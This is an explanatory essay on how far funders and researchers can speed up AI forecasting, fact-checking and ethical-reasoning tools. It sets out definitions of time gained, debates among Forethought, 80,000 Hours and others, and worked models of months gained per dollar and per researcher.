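# How much earlier can deliberate effort bring AI forecasting and reasoning tools?

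## What it means to bring a capability forward in time

Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people find out what is true or likely. Most current ones run on large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. The developers of these models will probably build many epistemic tools, since customers will pay for good predictions and reliable answers. But some researchers and funders want the tools sooner than the market would supply them. To estimate how much sooner their money and labour can make the tools arrive, we first need some definitions.

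An epistemic capability is an AI system's ability to help people understand the world, for example by forecasting, checking facts or reasoning about hard questions. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) distinguishes understanding, which includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from building, which includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. Builders usually learn quickly whether something works, and they can often model it precisely. People trying to understand the world have to combine messy evidence from many fields, and political bias hinders them more often. There are exceptions on both sides, but Forethought thinks the differences may be large enough for someone to advance understanding separately from building.

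Three examples, all of them from the list in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), give an idea of the range.

A forecasting system takes a question about the future and returns a probability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger asked a system sold by FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) said 5 to 10%. The similarity of these answers doesn't show that they are accurate, and the outcome may not be known until 2040.

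A fact checker takes a claim and reports how well the evidence supports it. It might also grade other AI systems for truthfulness. How useful it is depends heavily on whether people on both sides of a dispute trust it.

An aid to reasoning about ethics might help someone imagine what a moral principle would lead to in practice, or show that a moral disagreement rests on a disagreement about facts. It is the hardest of the three to put a date on. A forecast can be scored once the event has happened, but moral advice has no answer key, so it is much harder to say when AI began to give good moral advice than when it began to forecast well.

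### Three arrival dates

A capability can be said to "arrive" on any of three dates. The capability date is the first day on which some existing model could do the task if given the right instructions and information. Nobody observes this date directly, because a public demonstration proves only that it has passed. The tool date is when someone offers a product that a person without special skill can use and afford. The use date is when the people whose decisions the tool is meant to improve begin to rely on it. Who those people are depends on the purpose. Forethought has in mind AI companies, governments and opposition parties, and would like them to get strong tools at about the same time so that each can check the others.

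AI forecasting shows how far apart the dates can be. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its public test, ForecastBench, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter piece by a forecaster who works with Preseen. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time. So the capability date for the usual short-range questions has passed or is close, and the $8 forecast shows that the tool date has passed too. Use is patchier. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen named hedge funds as the quickest buyers. The article also mentions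 some work by another start-up, Mantic, for the British government, but AI forecasting is mostly not yet used to improve public decisions.

AI forecasting tools may take a long time to be widely used, if human forecasting is any guide. Forethought guesses that judgmental forecasting never spread widely among people because its methods, though useful, do not let an outsider with good forecasting habits beat an experienced professional, and professions change their habits slowly. It expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, partly because people are already used to measuring AI performance in numbers. Astral Codex Ten is more pessimistic. The blogger asked two systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, a cause to which the blogger's own movement has committed a great deal. They answered 1% and 2.2%, and the blogger set both answers aside because the question seemed outside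 what such systems do well. That may have been the right decision, but it means that someone can have the tool, read its answer and still decide as before. This is why Telling the Future suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts may be harder than producing them.

Collecting training data or building software around a model can bring forward the capability date and the tool date. The use date often depends on other things, such as a better interface, a brand that people trust, or a privacy system that cautious institutions require. Forethought lists all of these as ways to speed up an application. As a hypothetical example, if a ministry buys software only once a year, in September, a team that finishes its tool in October instead of the following April makes the tool date six months earlier but doesn't change the use date, because the ministry can't buy the tool until the next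 September either way.

### The default path

The default path is how and when a capability would arrive without deliberate effort to speed it up. It includes everything others would have done: products from large AI companies, start-ups, academic work, and improvements in general models. People disagree about how much earlier than this deliberate effort could bring a capability, and the answer probably differs from tool to tool.

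The effect of an effort is the difference between two dates:

time gained = use date on the default path − actual use date

Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the same idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treats a discovery as moving information from a later time to an earlier one. The discovery's value is then the value of having the information sooner, which can be tiny even when the information itself is very valuable.

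Once a team has released its tool, we can only estimate when a similar one would have arrived without the team's effort, and every figure for time gained depends on that estimate. It can be based on when a rival produced something similar, how fast general models were improving, or what people in the field think, but all of these can mislead. For example, the rival may have copied the first team and so finished earlier than it would have alone, which makes the effort look less useful than it was. Or the rival may have dropped its project after learning it had been beaten, and so never finished, which makes the effort look more useful than it was.

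For this reason, an estimate should usually give a range of possible gains. Suppose people start using a tool in January 2027, and without the effort they would have been equally likely to start in February 2027 or January 2028. The expected gain is six and a half months, but the real gain is either one month or twelve, and nobody will find out which.

The time gained also depends on whose effort one removes. The mathematician Haggstrom gives the example of two groups that announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Suppose that they worked independently, that the second proof adds nothing to the first, and that without either group the proof would have taken another ten years (a figure Haggstrom made up for the sake of argument). If one removes either group, the proof still arrives on the same day, so neither group alone gained any time. If one removes both, it arrives ten years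 later. Haggstrom finds this combination strange. The economist Robin Hanson draws a stronger conclusion in *The Function of Prizes*, on Overcoming Bias: each of several simultaneous discoveries contributes almost nothing at the margin, and rewards should push researchers to coordinate instead.

The puzzle is mostly resolved by specifying who is choosing. A researcher deciding whether to join a field that already has a strong team should compare joining only with what would happen if he or she stayed out. A foundation that pays for both teams should compare having both with having neither, and then ask separately what the second team added. In that second comparison, Hanson is right about the waste, unless the foundation could not have known beforehand which team would succeed.

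### Leads and time gained

A lead is how many months before general-purpose models a specialised system reaches a given level of performance. Time gained is how many months earlier the capability reaches the people who need it than it would have by default. It is easy to measure a lead and report it as time gained.

Suppose a team releases a fact checker on 1 March and general-purpose models match its accuracy on 1 September, giving the team a six-month lead. On 8 March, a rival releases an equally good fact checker, which it would have released that day anyway. Newspapers choose a fact checker at the end of March and have it running by June. Without the team, they would have bought the rival's product at the same time and also had it running by June, so the team's six-month lead over general-purpose models gained the world nothing.

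The reverse can also happen. A second team might have no technical lead, but put an ordinary model in a decent interface and spend a year persuading editors to try it. If the editors start a year earlier than they otherwise would have, the time gained is twelve months, even though the lead is zero.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasters and will match top humans by the end of the year. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, uses a different method and estimates a gap of about nine months. Both figures measure how far specialised forecasters are ahead of general models, not how much sooner a minister or a laboratory director will have good forecasts available.

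Persistence is how long a lead lasts before general models or competitors catch up. If general models need six months to reach the level of a system that is never updated, that system stays ahead for six months at most. A team that rebuilds its system on every new model may stay six months ahead for years, but it has to repeat the work each time. Forethought expects much of the work that improves epistemic capabilities in the short run to stop mattering after a couple of years. Sometimes methods that use more computing power overtake methods that rely on human cleverness (AI researchers call this "the bitter lesson"), and sometimes richer organisations do the same work better. Forethought also thinks a short-lived project can have lasting benefits, such as people who know how to improve the next model faster.

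Crowding out is the part of an effort that only replaces work others would have done. If a foundation hires five engineers to build a forecasting tool, and two of them would otherwise have built much the same tool at a start-up, two-fifths of the engineering is crowded out. A proper estimate of time gained already accounts for what would have happened anyway, so subtracting the crowded-out share from it would be double counting. The share is still worth knowing, because a funder can use it to understand why an expensive project moved the date so little.

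Assessing a case of deliberate acceleration therefore requires four numbers: how much time it gained, how much it cost, how long the advantage lasted, and how much of the work would have happened anyway. The invented fact checker, with a budget of, say, $2 million, gained zero months and kept its advantage for one week, and almost all of the work would have happened anyway. All four numbers are seldom available for real cases.

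### How to score a forecaster

Most measured leads come from forecasting, where two terms recur. A base model here is a general-purpose model as its developer released it, though engineers also use the term for a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. A scaffold is the software around a model that improves it at one task without retraining, through methods such as search, prompts, repeated runs and averaging.

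The line between a bare model and a scaffolded one is not sharp. To compare models, Metaculus runs simple bots that already have a small scaffold. Each makes one internet search, uses one plain prompt, forecasts five times and submits a combination of the five. The prompt, as printed in Metaculus's results for spring 2026, tells the model to note the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes before it gives a probability. GreeneiBot2, which won that tournament, did far more, by its maker's account. It ran several research services in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question, checked its forecasts against the platform's rules and combined several runs. ForecastBench doesn't give its baseline models news or average their forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The same scaffold should therefore look better against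 ForecastBench's baseline than against Metaculus's, and the choice of baseline will also affect the estimated lead in months.

The Brier score, one of two scores in common use, is the average squared error of probability forecasts, so lower is better. The error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives 90% and 70% to two events that happen, and 20% and 60% to two that do not, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.36, and the Brier score is their average, 0.125. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

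The peer score is Metaculus's measure of how much better a forecaster did than the others on the same questions; higher is better. It starts from the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as the average difference between a forecaster's logarithm and everyone else's, multiplied by 100:

peer score = 100 × average of (ln p<sub>own</sub> − ln p<sub>other</sub>)

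If Ann gives an event an 80% chance, Bob and Carla each give it 50%, and it happens, the logarithm of Ann's probability is −0.223 and the logarithm of each of the others' is −0.693. Ann scores +47, and Bob and Carla score about −23.5 each. The scores on a question always sum to zero. On a yes-or-no question they can range from −691 to +691, though good bots average between 10 and 20 over a tournament. Tournament reports mostly use the "spot" version, which counts only the forecast standing at one fixed moment.

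Forecasters get the best average Brier and peer scores by stating the probabilities they really believe. A Brier score depends on how hard the questions were, so 0.10 on one set may be a worse performance than 0.15 on another. A peer score adjusts for difficulty by comparing forecasters on the same questions, but it depends on who else took part. If every bot in a tournament improves by the same amount, their peer scores stay the same. A gap in points between a scaffold and its base model is therefore meaningful only when both answered the same questions against the same field. Converting that gap into months also requires an estimate of how fast base models gain points.

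## The proposal to speed up epistemic tools, and the objection that they will come anyway

In March 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a non-profit research group, argued that people who work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) should try to make certain AI applications arrive sooner. These included epistemic tools, tools that help people coordinate (such as automated negotiators), and tools aimed at one particular danger (such as AI systems that do safety research).

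Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine speeding up a valuable application by decades, because companies will usually build one fairly soon after it becomes possible. If the application obviously makes money or is in fashion, they think deliberate effort may bring it forward by only a few weeks or months. They think an application could arrive many months or even years earlier if customers have little reason to pay for it, if it is hard to picture in advance, or if something other than AI is holding it up.

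They offer no measurements for these ranges. They argue that money and skilled people are still flowing into AI, which suggests that good opportunities outnumber the people pursuing them, so someone who moves money and labour to a given application should be able to speed it up a little. This is a decent reason to think the gain is more than zero, but it applies equally to video games and fact checkers, and it doesn't show how large the gain is. They think even a few weeks could matter if AI is improving so fast that a protective tool could arrive just before the danger it guards against instead of just after.

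### Ways to move the date

Developers improve a model at a task by training it on examples or grading its attempts, so progress is slow where good examples are scarce and nobody knows how to grade. Forethought therefore suggests collecting data that a future tool will need, such as records of known mistakes for a tool that warns decision-makers, or the working notes and conversations behind finished research. It also suggests building benchmarks, which are standard tests of a capability. Developers like to compete on benchmarks, and they can also use some of them to train a system automatically, as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself.

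Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, gives a reason to think that the shortage of data matters most for reasoning tools. In a comment on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* (2026), he pointed out that AI systems learn far less from each example than people do. They can make up for this in games, mathematics and coding, where feedback is plentiful, but they lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. The post's author agreed that epistemic ability would get ahead of other abilities only if models learned differently, developers invested heavily in data about good reasoning on fuzzy questions, or the models had a lot of scaffolding. If they are right, a good ethical adviser is a long way off by default, and work on data might bring it forward by more than a few weeks.

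Scaffolds are a quicker way to raise performance. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that the next generation of models may make a scaffold obsolete, but they think it can still be worth building if it improves performance during a critical period or speeds up the production of useful data.

Computing power is likely to matter more as AI systems take over research and development, because whoever allocates it will increasingly decide which applications improve. A small charity can't buy much of it, but might persuade an AI company or a government to set some aside. The remaining obstacles, such as clumsy interfaces and institutions that aren't ready to adopt anything new, mostly delay when people start using the tools.

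A team can start most of this work without anyone's permission, whereas people who want to slow down a dangerous technology often have to get companies or governments to agree.

### Would the tools come anyway?

In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that strong and lasting accelerations are hard to achieve. They think a smaller one can be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time, even if it soon fades, or if it lasts long enough for early progress to help later progress. Both cases require some acceleration, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss several reasons why there might be almost none.

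Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that people can work on tools that companies have little reason to build. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, expects financial traders to pay for good forecasts, but sees much less commercial pressure for forecasts on other subjects or for tools that reason about ethics.

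Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are some evidence for this. In *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public epistemics* (2026), a writer from FutureSearch, which sold the $8 forecast on colds, notes that some real-money markets now have high volumes and accurate probabilities. But the writer finds few valuable questions on Kalshi and Polymarket, and blames the profit motive. The writer wants grants to fund information about the future of AI because it is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid.

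Others think the grants have already been tried without success. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* was written by a forecaster who was top-ranked on Manifold, a prediction platform, for about a year. It estimates that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money, have put close to $100 million into forecasting without a tangible result. It also argues that the market would have paid for the platforms itself. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the main recipients, replied that its research had informed some very important decisions, but that much of the evidence was confidential. Another commenter objected that a forecast can inform a policy without improving it.

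Little of that money seems to have gone to AI tools, so it is not a direct test of them. But the dispute shows two different reasons a tool can be neglected. If its benefits are spread over many people who will not pay for it, a grant can bring forward both the tool date and the use date. If the people who ought to use it don't want it, a grant brings forward only the tool date, and no time is gained.

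Charitable effort may also push companies out. Suppose that a fact checker takes 240 engineer-months to build and a company has ten engineers working on it, so that it will be ready in 24 months. A foundation then pays for ten more engineers. If the company carries on, the tool is ready in 12 months. If the company moves its own engineers to another project at once, the tool still takes 24 months, and the foundation has gained nothing. If the company takes six months to react, the tool is ready in 18 months and the gain is six. (This assumes that the two teams share their work and that twenty engineers are twice as fast as ten, which is generous.)

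In its reply, Forethought relies on this kind of delay and suggests that the market might take a year or two to adjust. In the example, a one-year delay would preserve the whole gain, so crowding out should worry a funder less when the project is short. If a charity shows that a tool is valuable, companies may even invest more than they would have otherwise.

Another worry is that AI systems will soon be able to copy the work with almost no effort. This limits the gain but doesn't remove it. If a team finishes a tool in January 2027, and an AI system would have built the same tool over a weekend in January 2028, the tool still arrives a year earlier. That year may not be worth the team's effort, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agree that waiting is sometimes better. They suggest choosing work that AI will be slow to automate, such as work with human participants or biological experiments.

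New models might also make the work irrelevant, just as deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that one can aim for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, and prefer good datasets to scaffolds built for a particular model. This is in slight tension with their case for scaffolds. Unlike a dataset, a scaffold that will soon be obsolete is valuable only if it arrives at the right time, which someone has to predict.

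Forecasting shows how quickly the default timeline can change. According to the FutureSearch writer, the Forecasting Research Institute projected earlier in 2026 that AI would match its superforecasters in January 2027, based on models with minimal scaffolding. In July, the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. The two statements may cover different kinds of system, but if they cover the same kind, a team that had planned to reach parity in October, three months ahead of the projection, would have finished three months after the announcement.

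80,000 Hours adds that a project that others overtake may still have helped if it attracted investment or taught people something that brought the next milestone forward. This is plausible but hard to check. Crowding out can compound too, because a company that leaves the field doesn't contribute to the next milestone.

### Which gains last

Lukas Finnveden had turned the problem of obsolescence into a test for choosing projects about half a year earlier, in his August 2024 essay for Forethought. He argues that a project should use methods that improve as computing power grows, instead of writing human expertise into the system. It should also avoid anything that other people will build better because they have stronger incentives and more money. He advises against working on agents that can pursue long tasks, or on better ways to train models on synthetic data (data generated by other models).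 Both would improve forecasting a great deal, but AI companies will do that work anyway.

Automatic question-writing is one project that passes. Some AI systems would write questions about tomorrow's news, others would forecast the answers, and a third group would read the next day's paper and score the forecasts. With more computing power, the same system produces more questions to train on. Finnveden also favours benchmarks, because developers may keep trying to beat a good one for a long time.

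He would also like people to start on "past-casting", which means testing a forecaster on past events it has not seen. Doing this well requires knowing when each document was written and checking that no later edit reveals what happened. One way to get suitable models is to train them on text in chronological order. A developer has to commit to that before a large training run begins, and will not want to risk it without trying it on smaller models first.

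People are harder to test this way because they can't forget what they already know. Finnveden thinks that experiments on which kinds of AI argument lead people towards the truth, and which mislead them, may therefore need to start early. Computing power does little to shorten these experiments. This is a different reason to expect a gain to last, and it matters more if AI systems learn to do most of the other work.

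Finnveden sees some value in building tools early even if the gains don't last, because people acquire skills and because the tools serve as demonstrations. An impressive AI forecaster might lead an AI company or a government to invest earlier, or lead outsiders to demand more transparency from AI companies. It would also start to build a track record that people can consult later. A demonstration can have these effects even if its methods stop working on newer models or a richer organisation eventually outcompetes its makers.

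Suppose a demonstration persuades an AI company to set up a forecasting team a year earlier than it otherwise would, and the team needs two years either way. This gains a year, even if general models overtake the original demonstration within six months. Finnveden is only moderately keen on this route because he doesn't know whether such demonstrations would persuade anyone. People may judge AI by their general impression of how clever the latest model is, in which case a good forecasting demonstration would change very little.

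### When AI does the building

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) examines what happens to the proposal as AI systems do more of the development. According to the paper, the main constraint two years earlier was the quality of the models. Many useful tools could now run on existing models, and they don't exist mainly because nobody has put in enough work to build them. But as AI takes over research and engineering, anyone with a large compute budget will be able to buy that work.

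The FutureSearch writer's experiment gives some idea of how easy it has become to build these tools. The writer spent a few days using AI coding tools to build software that broke twelve broad questions about AI strategy into smaller ones that someone could forecast. The writer then picked 36 of the smaller questions, had an AI model break each into ten research questions, and had AI agents research five of the 36 in full. The agents sometimes did the key tasks well, though at least one question had a deadline that was probably too early. The writer chose the most promising examples by hand, so the experiment is weak evidence about quality but reasonable evidence about how much effort a prototype takes.

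If building software generally becomes this easy, a head start will not last long. Forethought expects compute, trust and ground truth to become constraints instead. Trust matters because a good tool achieves nothing if people rely on a worse one or on none at all. Without ground truth, meaning a way to check whether an answer is right, it is hard to make a good tool excellent.

So some kinds of work will keep their value for longer than others. Forethought recommends collecting human judgements about what wise decisions look like, and recording researchers' internal discussions, because both happen at human speed. Even a large number of AI engineers couldn't later recover a discussion that nobody recorded. Forethought also recommends designing ways for models to train themselves towards the truth, since models may be able to benefit from such a method before they could think of it. Groups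 with little money can persuade richer ones to spend compute on epistemic tools. They can also publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may be cheaper than building their own.

Forethought reaches different conclusions about its three example tools. Forecasting already has investors and a clear test of accuracy, so Forethought thinks the most useful contribution may be data infrastructure, including models trained only on data from before a fixed date. Finnveden wanted something similar in 2024.

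For tools that track misinformation, the main problem is trust. Building a good one today takes editorial judgement and expertise, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations are more likely to have. Automation would weaken this advantage, because compute is available to everyone who can pay. A mediocre tool that people adopt early may also be hard to displace. Forethought still favours moving early, arguing that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway. Whether speeding up these tools helps therefore depends on which one arrives first.

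The case for speeding up AI tools is least clear for conceptual and ethical reasoning. People are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or only feels satisfying, so a developer who trains a model on their approval might end up with a very persuasive model instead of an accurate one. In the comments on *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Wei Dai argued that the only way to be highly confident of avoiding this is to understand what good philosophy is. One of the article's authors replied that they were aiming for measures that help somewhat without giving that confidence, and that even a full solution might fail because people might not care about doing good philosophy. Developers can therefore easily release something called an ethical adviser sooner, and if it isn't any good, that will be hard to show.

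Another commenter there was more hopeful about the market, arguing that as more businesses adopt AI, they will have more reason to prefer correct systems over pleasant ones, so general models may become more truthful without any charitable effort. The more this happens, the less a separate epistemics project can bring forward. The same commenter worried that better epistemics would make AI systems more capable in general, a downside that any estimate of time gained leaves out.

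### How many people should work on this?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would like perhaps around 30% of the people who work on existential risk to focus on such applications now, and think that more than half could be reasonable later. They argue that many people can work on this in parallel, whereas in politics they would compete for a few influential positions. 80,000 Hours is more cautious. It would like perhaps a few hundred more people with good judgement and an entrepreneurial streak to work in the area, which it lists as only "sometimes recommended".

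The staffing figures don't show that 80,000 Hours expects smaller gains than Forethought. Suppose that 2,000 people work on existential risk (a figure invented for the arithmetic). Thirty per cent of them, or 600 people, would put in 1,200 person-years over two years. That is 400 person-years for each month gained if they brought a set of important tools forward by three months, and 50 if they brought it forward by two years. Three hundred people would put in 600 person-years over the same period, so they would also use 400 person-years per month if they gained a month and a half. At the low end of its own range, then, Forethought's advice makes sense only if gaining a month is worth more than 400 person-years of whatever those people would otherwise have done. At the high end, a month needs to be worth only more than 50. The staffing figure alone doesn't show which gain Forethought expects.

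80,000 Hours takes a similar view of timing to Forethought's. It suggests that getting tools for verifying agreements just a few months earlier could let people settle critical safety commitments before dangerous AI systems exist. It also compares AI tools with the COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived in late 2020 although, by its account, researchers had proven the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s. The comparison shows that products can arrive long after the technology they use, but not how much of that delay deliberate effort could have removed, since nobody could have made the vaccines before the virus existed.

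80,000 Hours is cautious mainly because it is unsure which work would be useful. The field is young, some projects might do harm, and there are few jobs to apply for. It hopes that a few hundred people would find out what works and make it easier for others to follow, and it accepts that Forethought may be right to want more people. That number is a guess at how many people it takes to explore the field, and it could rise or fall once it is clear how much time early projects gained.

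One reader who replied to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt disagreed with them about timing. This reader would put the share nearer to 5% than 30%, because politicians, executives and academics would all love better predictions, so companies will build most epistemic tools by default. The reply was that a market will come eventually, but the point is to have the tools before then, and companies may find more profitable things to build first. In a hypothetical field of 2,000 people, 5% would be 100, which is fewer than 80,000 Hours is asking for.

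## Models of time gained per dollar and per researcher

Forethought's staffing advice looks good if gaining a month takes 50 person-years and doubtful if it takes 400, and both numbers depend on guesses about how much time is gained. A better estimate needs a model of how many months a given amount of money or labour would gain. In the effort model, a tool arrives when people have put a fixed amount of work into it. In the rising-curve model, it arrives when AI performance passes a certain level, and general AI progress raises performance even if nobody works on the tool.

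### The effort model

Suppose that a tool arrives on the day when total spending on it reaches a fixed sum, no matter who spends the money. A funder adds an extra sum, D. The rest of the field now has D less to spend, so it finishes sooner, by however long it would have taken to spend D at the end:

time gained ≈ D ÷ yearly spending at the moment of arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2014) derived the same rule in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. If the solution would have come in year n, when the field spends R(n) dollars, an extra dollar brings it forward by 1/R(n) years.

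Suppose a field spends $20 million a year and will continue at that rate. An extra $10 million would pay for the last half-year of work, so the tool would arrive six months earlier.

Now suppose the field is spending $20 million a year today and doubles its spending every year, and the tool would arrive in three years. By then the field is spending $160 million a year. The same $10 million covers only a sixteenth of a year's work, so it gains about 23 days.

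The formula doesn't include the total cost of the tool. In the steady field, $10 million gains six months whether the tool needs $50 million or $500 million. This makes the model easier to use, because the difficulty of a research problem is usually the hardest thing to estimate. But the formula requires the field's budget when the tool arrives, and people tend to know only the present budget. Anyone who divided $10 million by today's $20 million budget in the doubling field would overestimate the gain eightfold.

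The same rule applies to researchers. If 100 researchers are working on a tool and their number stays the same, ten more researchers for two years add 20 person-years and bring the tool 2.4 months earlier. If the field will have 800 researchers when the tool arrives, the same addition gains nine days. The person-years needed to gain a month equal the number of researchers at arrival divided by twelve, or about 8 in the smaller field and 67 in the larger one. By the same calculation, the 50 and 400 person-years a month in the staffing example imply fields of 600 and 4,800 people at arrival. A field of 4,800 is easy to imagine if it includes everyone at AI companies who works on making models more accurate.

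In the steady field, the extra money also means that the other funders never spend their last $10 million on the tool and can use it for something else. Cotton-Barratt counts this as a second benefit, which he discounts for the wait and for the chance that the others will use the money less well. For a malaria vaccine, he suggests discounting it to perhaps 80%. He thinks the freed money will rarely change the total value by more than a factor of two for problems worth working on at all.

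### Diminishing returns to parallel work

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the speed of research, because some repeat each other's experiments and others wait for the same result before they can go on. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and often model it by making yearly output proportional to spending raised to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, quadrupling spending doubles yearly output.

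In the steady field, a power of 0.5 halves the gain. Near the current budget, 1% more money produces only 0.5% more output, so $10 million, which is half a year's budget, adds a quarter of a year's output, and the tool arrives three months earlier instead of six.

In the doubling field, the gain rises from 23 days to about 32, because the early money goes to a small field where there is less duplication. An extra $10 million received now again buys a quarter of a year's output at today's pace. At arrival, the field will be spending eight times as much as today but producing only 2.8 times as much (the square root of eight), so it would need 0.25 ÷ 2.8 years, or about 32 days, to do the same work. If the $10 million came just before arrival, it would gain only 11 days. Without diminishing returns, the timing would make no difference.

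For any power a, the rule for a small sum spent now is:

time gained ≈ a × D ÷ (S<sub>now</sub><sup>1−a</sup> × S<sub>arrival</sub><sup>a</sup>)

where S is the field's yearly spending. The table applies it to the same $10 million, keeping the default arrival date of the doubling field at three years.

| Power (a) | Steady field, $20M a year | Doubling field, $20M now and $160M at arrival |
|---|---|---|
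| 1 (no duplication) | 6 months | 23 days |
| 0.75 | 4.5 months | 29 days |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 32 days |
| 0.25 | 1.5 months | 27 days |

These figures are slightly too high, because $10 million is a large addition to a field of this size and would have diminishing returns. If the funder spread the money evenly over the first year, the doubling field with a power of 0.5 would gain about 25 days instead of 32.

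The power matters a great deal in the steady field and hardly at all in the doubling one. Its value is uncertain. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) meta-analysed estimates from the economic growth literature. Growth economists widely assume decreasing returns, but Sequeira and Neves note that the empirical results vary too much to say easily how strong the effect is. Even a precise average from that literature would describe research in general, and a team of twelve people building a fact checker might duplicate much less work, or much more. The 0.5 used here is a convenient round number.

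### Subtracting crowding out

Both versions of the formula use the net addition to the field, not the amount the funder paid. If a foundation gives $10 million and other funders withdraw $4 million in response, the field gains $6 million. Assuming no diminishing returns, this brings the tool forward by 3.6 months in the steady field and 14 days in the doubling one.

The gain also depends on when the other funders withdraw. Suppose that in the doubling field, with a power of 0.5, the foundation spends $10 million now and the other funders withdraw $10 million just before the tool would arrive. Crowding out is then complete in dollars, but the tool still arrives three weeks sooner, because the early money brings it forward by 32 days and the late withdrawal delays it by only 11. This gives some support to Forethought's argument that slow-moving markets leave room for a gain.

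Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that extra money doesn't change what others spend, but accepts that this could be wrong in either direction. He thinks extra money probably has no effect on other funders in the very short run, might or might not attract them in the medium run, and may displace them in the long run, when they notice that the best opportunities have gone. If $10 million attracted another $5 million to the steady field, the gain would be nine months instead of six.

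### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The models so far take the default arrival date as an input. But for many research problems, people can't estimate even roughly how much work is left. Cotton-Barratt proposes a way to reason about such cases in an earlier post in the same series.

He assumes that a problem has a difficulty, which is the amount of resources that will solve it, and that spending less achieves nothing. He is interested in cases where we don't know the difficulty to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, there should be no sum X for which we would put more than a 30% probability on the difficulty lying between X and 10X. A simple distribution that can satisfy this is the log-uniform one, which spreads the probability evenly over each doubling between a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then:

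ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose that solving a problem might take anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion, and that the cost has a 25% chance of falling in each tenfold range. Each doubling of total spending then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion, so returns are logarithmic.

This model strongly favours neglected problems. If people have spent $100 million on a problem without success, the next $10 million has about a 2% chance of solving it. If they have spent $1 billion, the chance is about 0.4%. The Pareto distribution is another natural choice, and Cotton-Barratt says it fits a state of extreme ignorance. It also favours neglected problems, because it makes the chance of success per dollar inversely proportional to past spending. Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from one problem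 to a research field, where the benefits come from many separate problems.

Logarithmic returns and stepping on toes are easy to confuse. Stepping on toes means that a dollar buys less work when many others are spending at the same time. Logarithmic returns would appear even if every dollar bought the same amount of work, because the more money has been spent on a problem without solving it, the less likely the next dollar is to solve it.

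Uncertainty about difficulty also changes the expected time gained. Suppose that in the doubling field the tool is equally likely to arrive in one, three or five years. The $10 million gains about three months if the tool arrives in one year, when the field spends $40 million, 23 days if it arrives in three, and 6 days if it arrives in five. The average is 40 days, well above the 23 days for the middle date. Most of the expected gain comes from the case where the problem is easy and the field is still small.

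Cotton-Barratt combines the two ideas into a formula for quick estimates. If p is the chance of success before total spending reaches y, and z is total spending to date, the expected benefit of an extra dollar is:

p × B ÷ (R(0) × ln(y/z))

where B is the yearly benefit of having the solution and R(0) is the field's current yearly spending. The growth rate of the budget cancels out (at least approximately). In a faster-growing field, a solution is likelier in any given year, but the budget stays small for less time.

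For nuclear fusion, he guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a working solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times the total so far. These guesses give $22 of benefit for each dollar, which he presents as a reason to do a more careful calculation, not as a finding. Leaving out B gives the time gained instead, and an extra $1 billion would bring fusion forward by an expected eight days. If success were certain and the budget stayed at $5 billion, the same money would gain 73 days. The expected gain is smaller because fusion may never arrive, or may arrive only after budgets have grown a great deal.

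The model uses only the logarithm of the highest plausible difficulty, so mistakes about that difficulty have little effect. If fusion might need 10,000 times past spending instead of 100 times, with the same 50% chance of success, the expected gain would only halve. A mistake about the current budget changes the expected gain proportionally. Cotton-Barratt thinks that his modelling assumptions together will usually make the answer wrong by no more than a factor of two or three.

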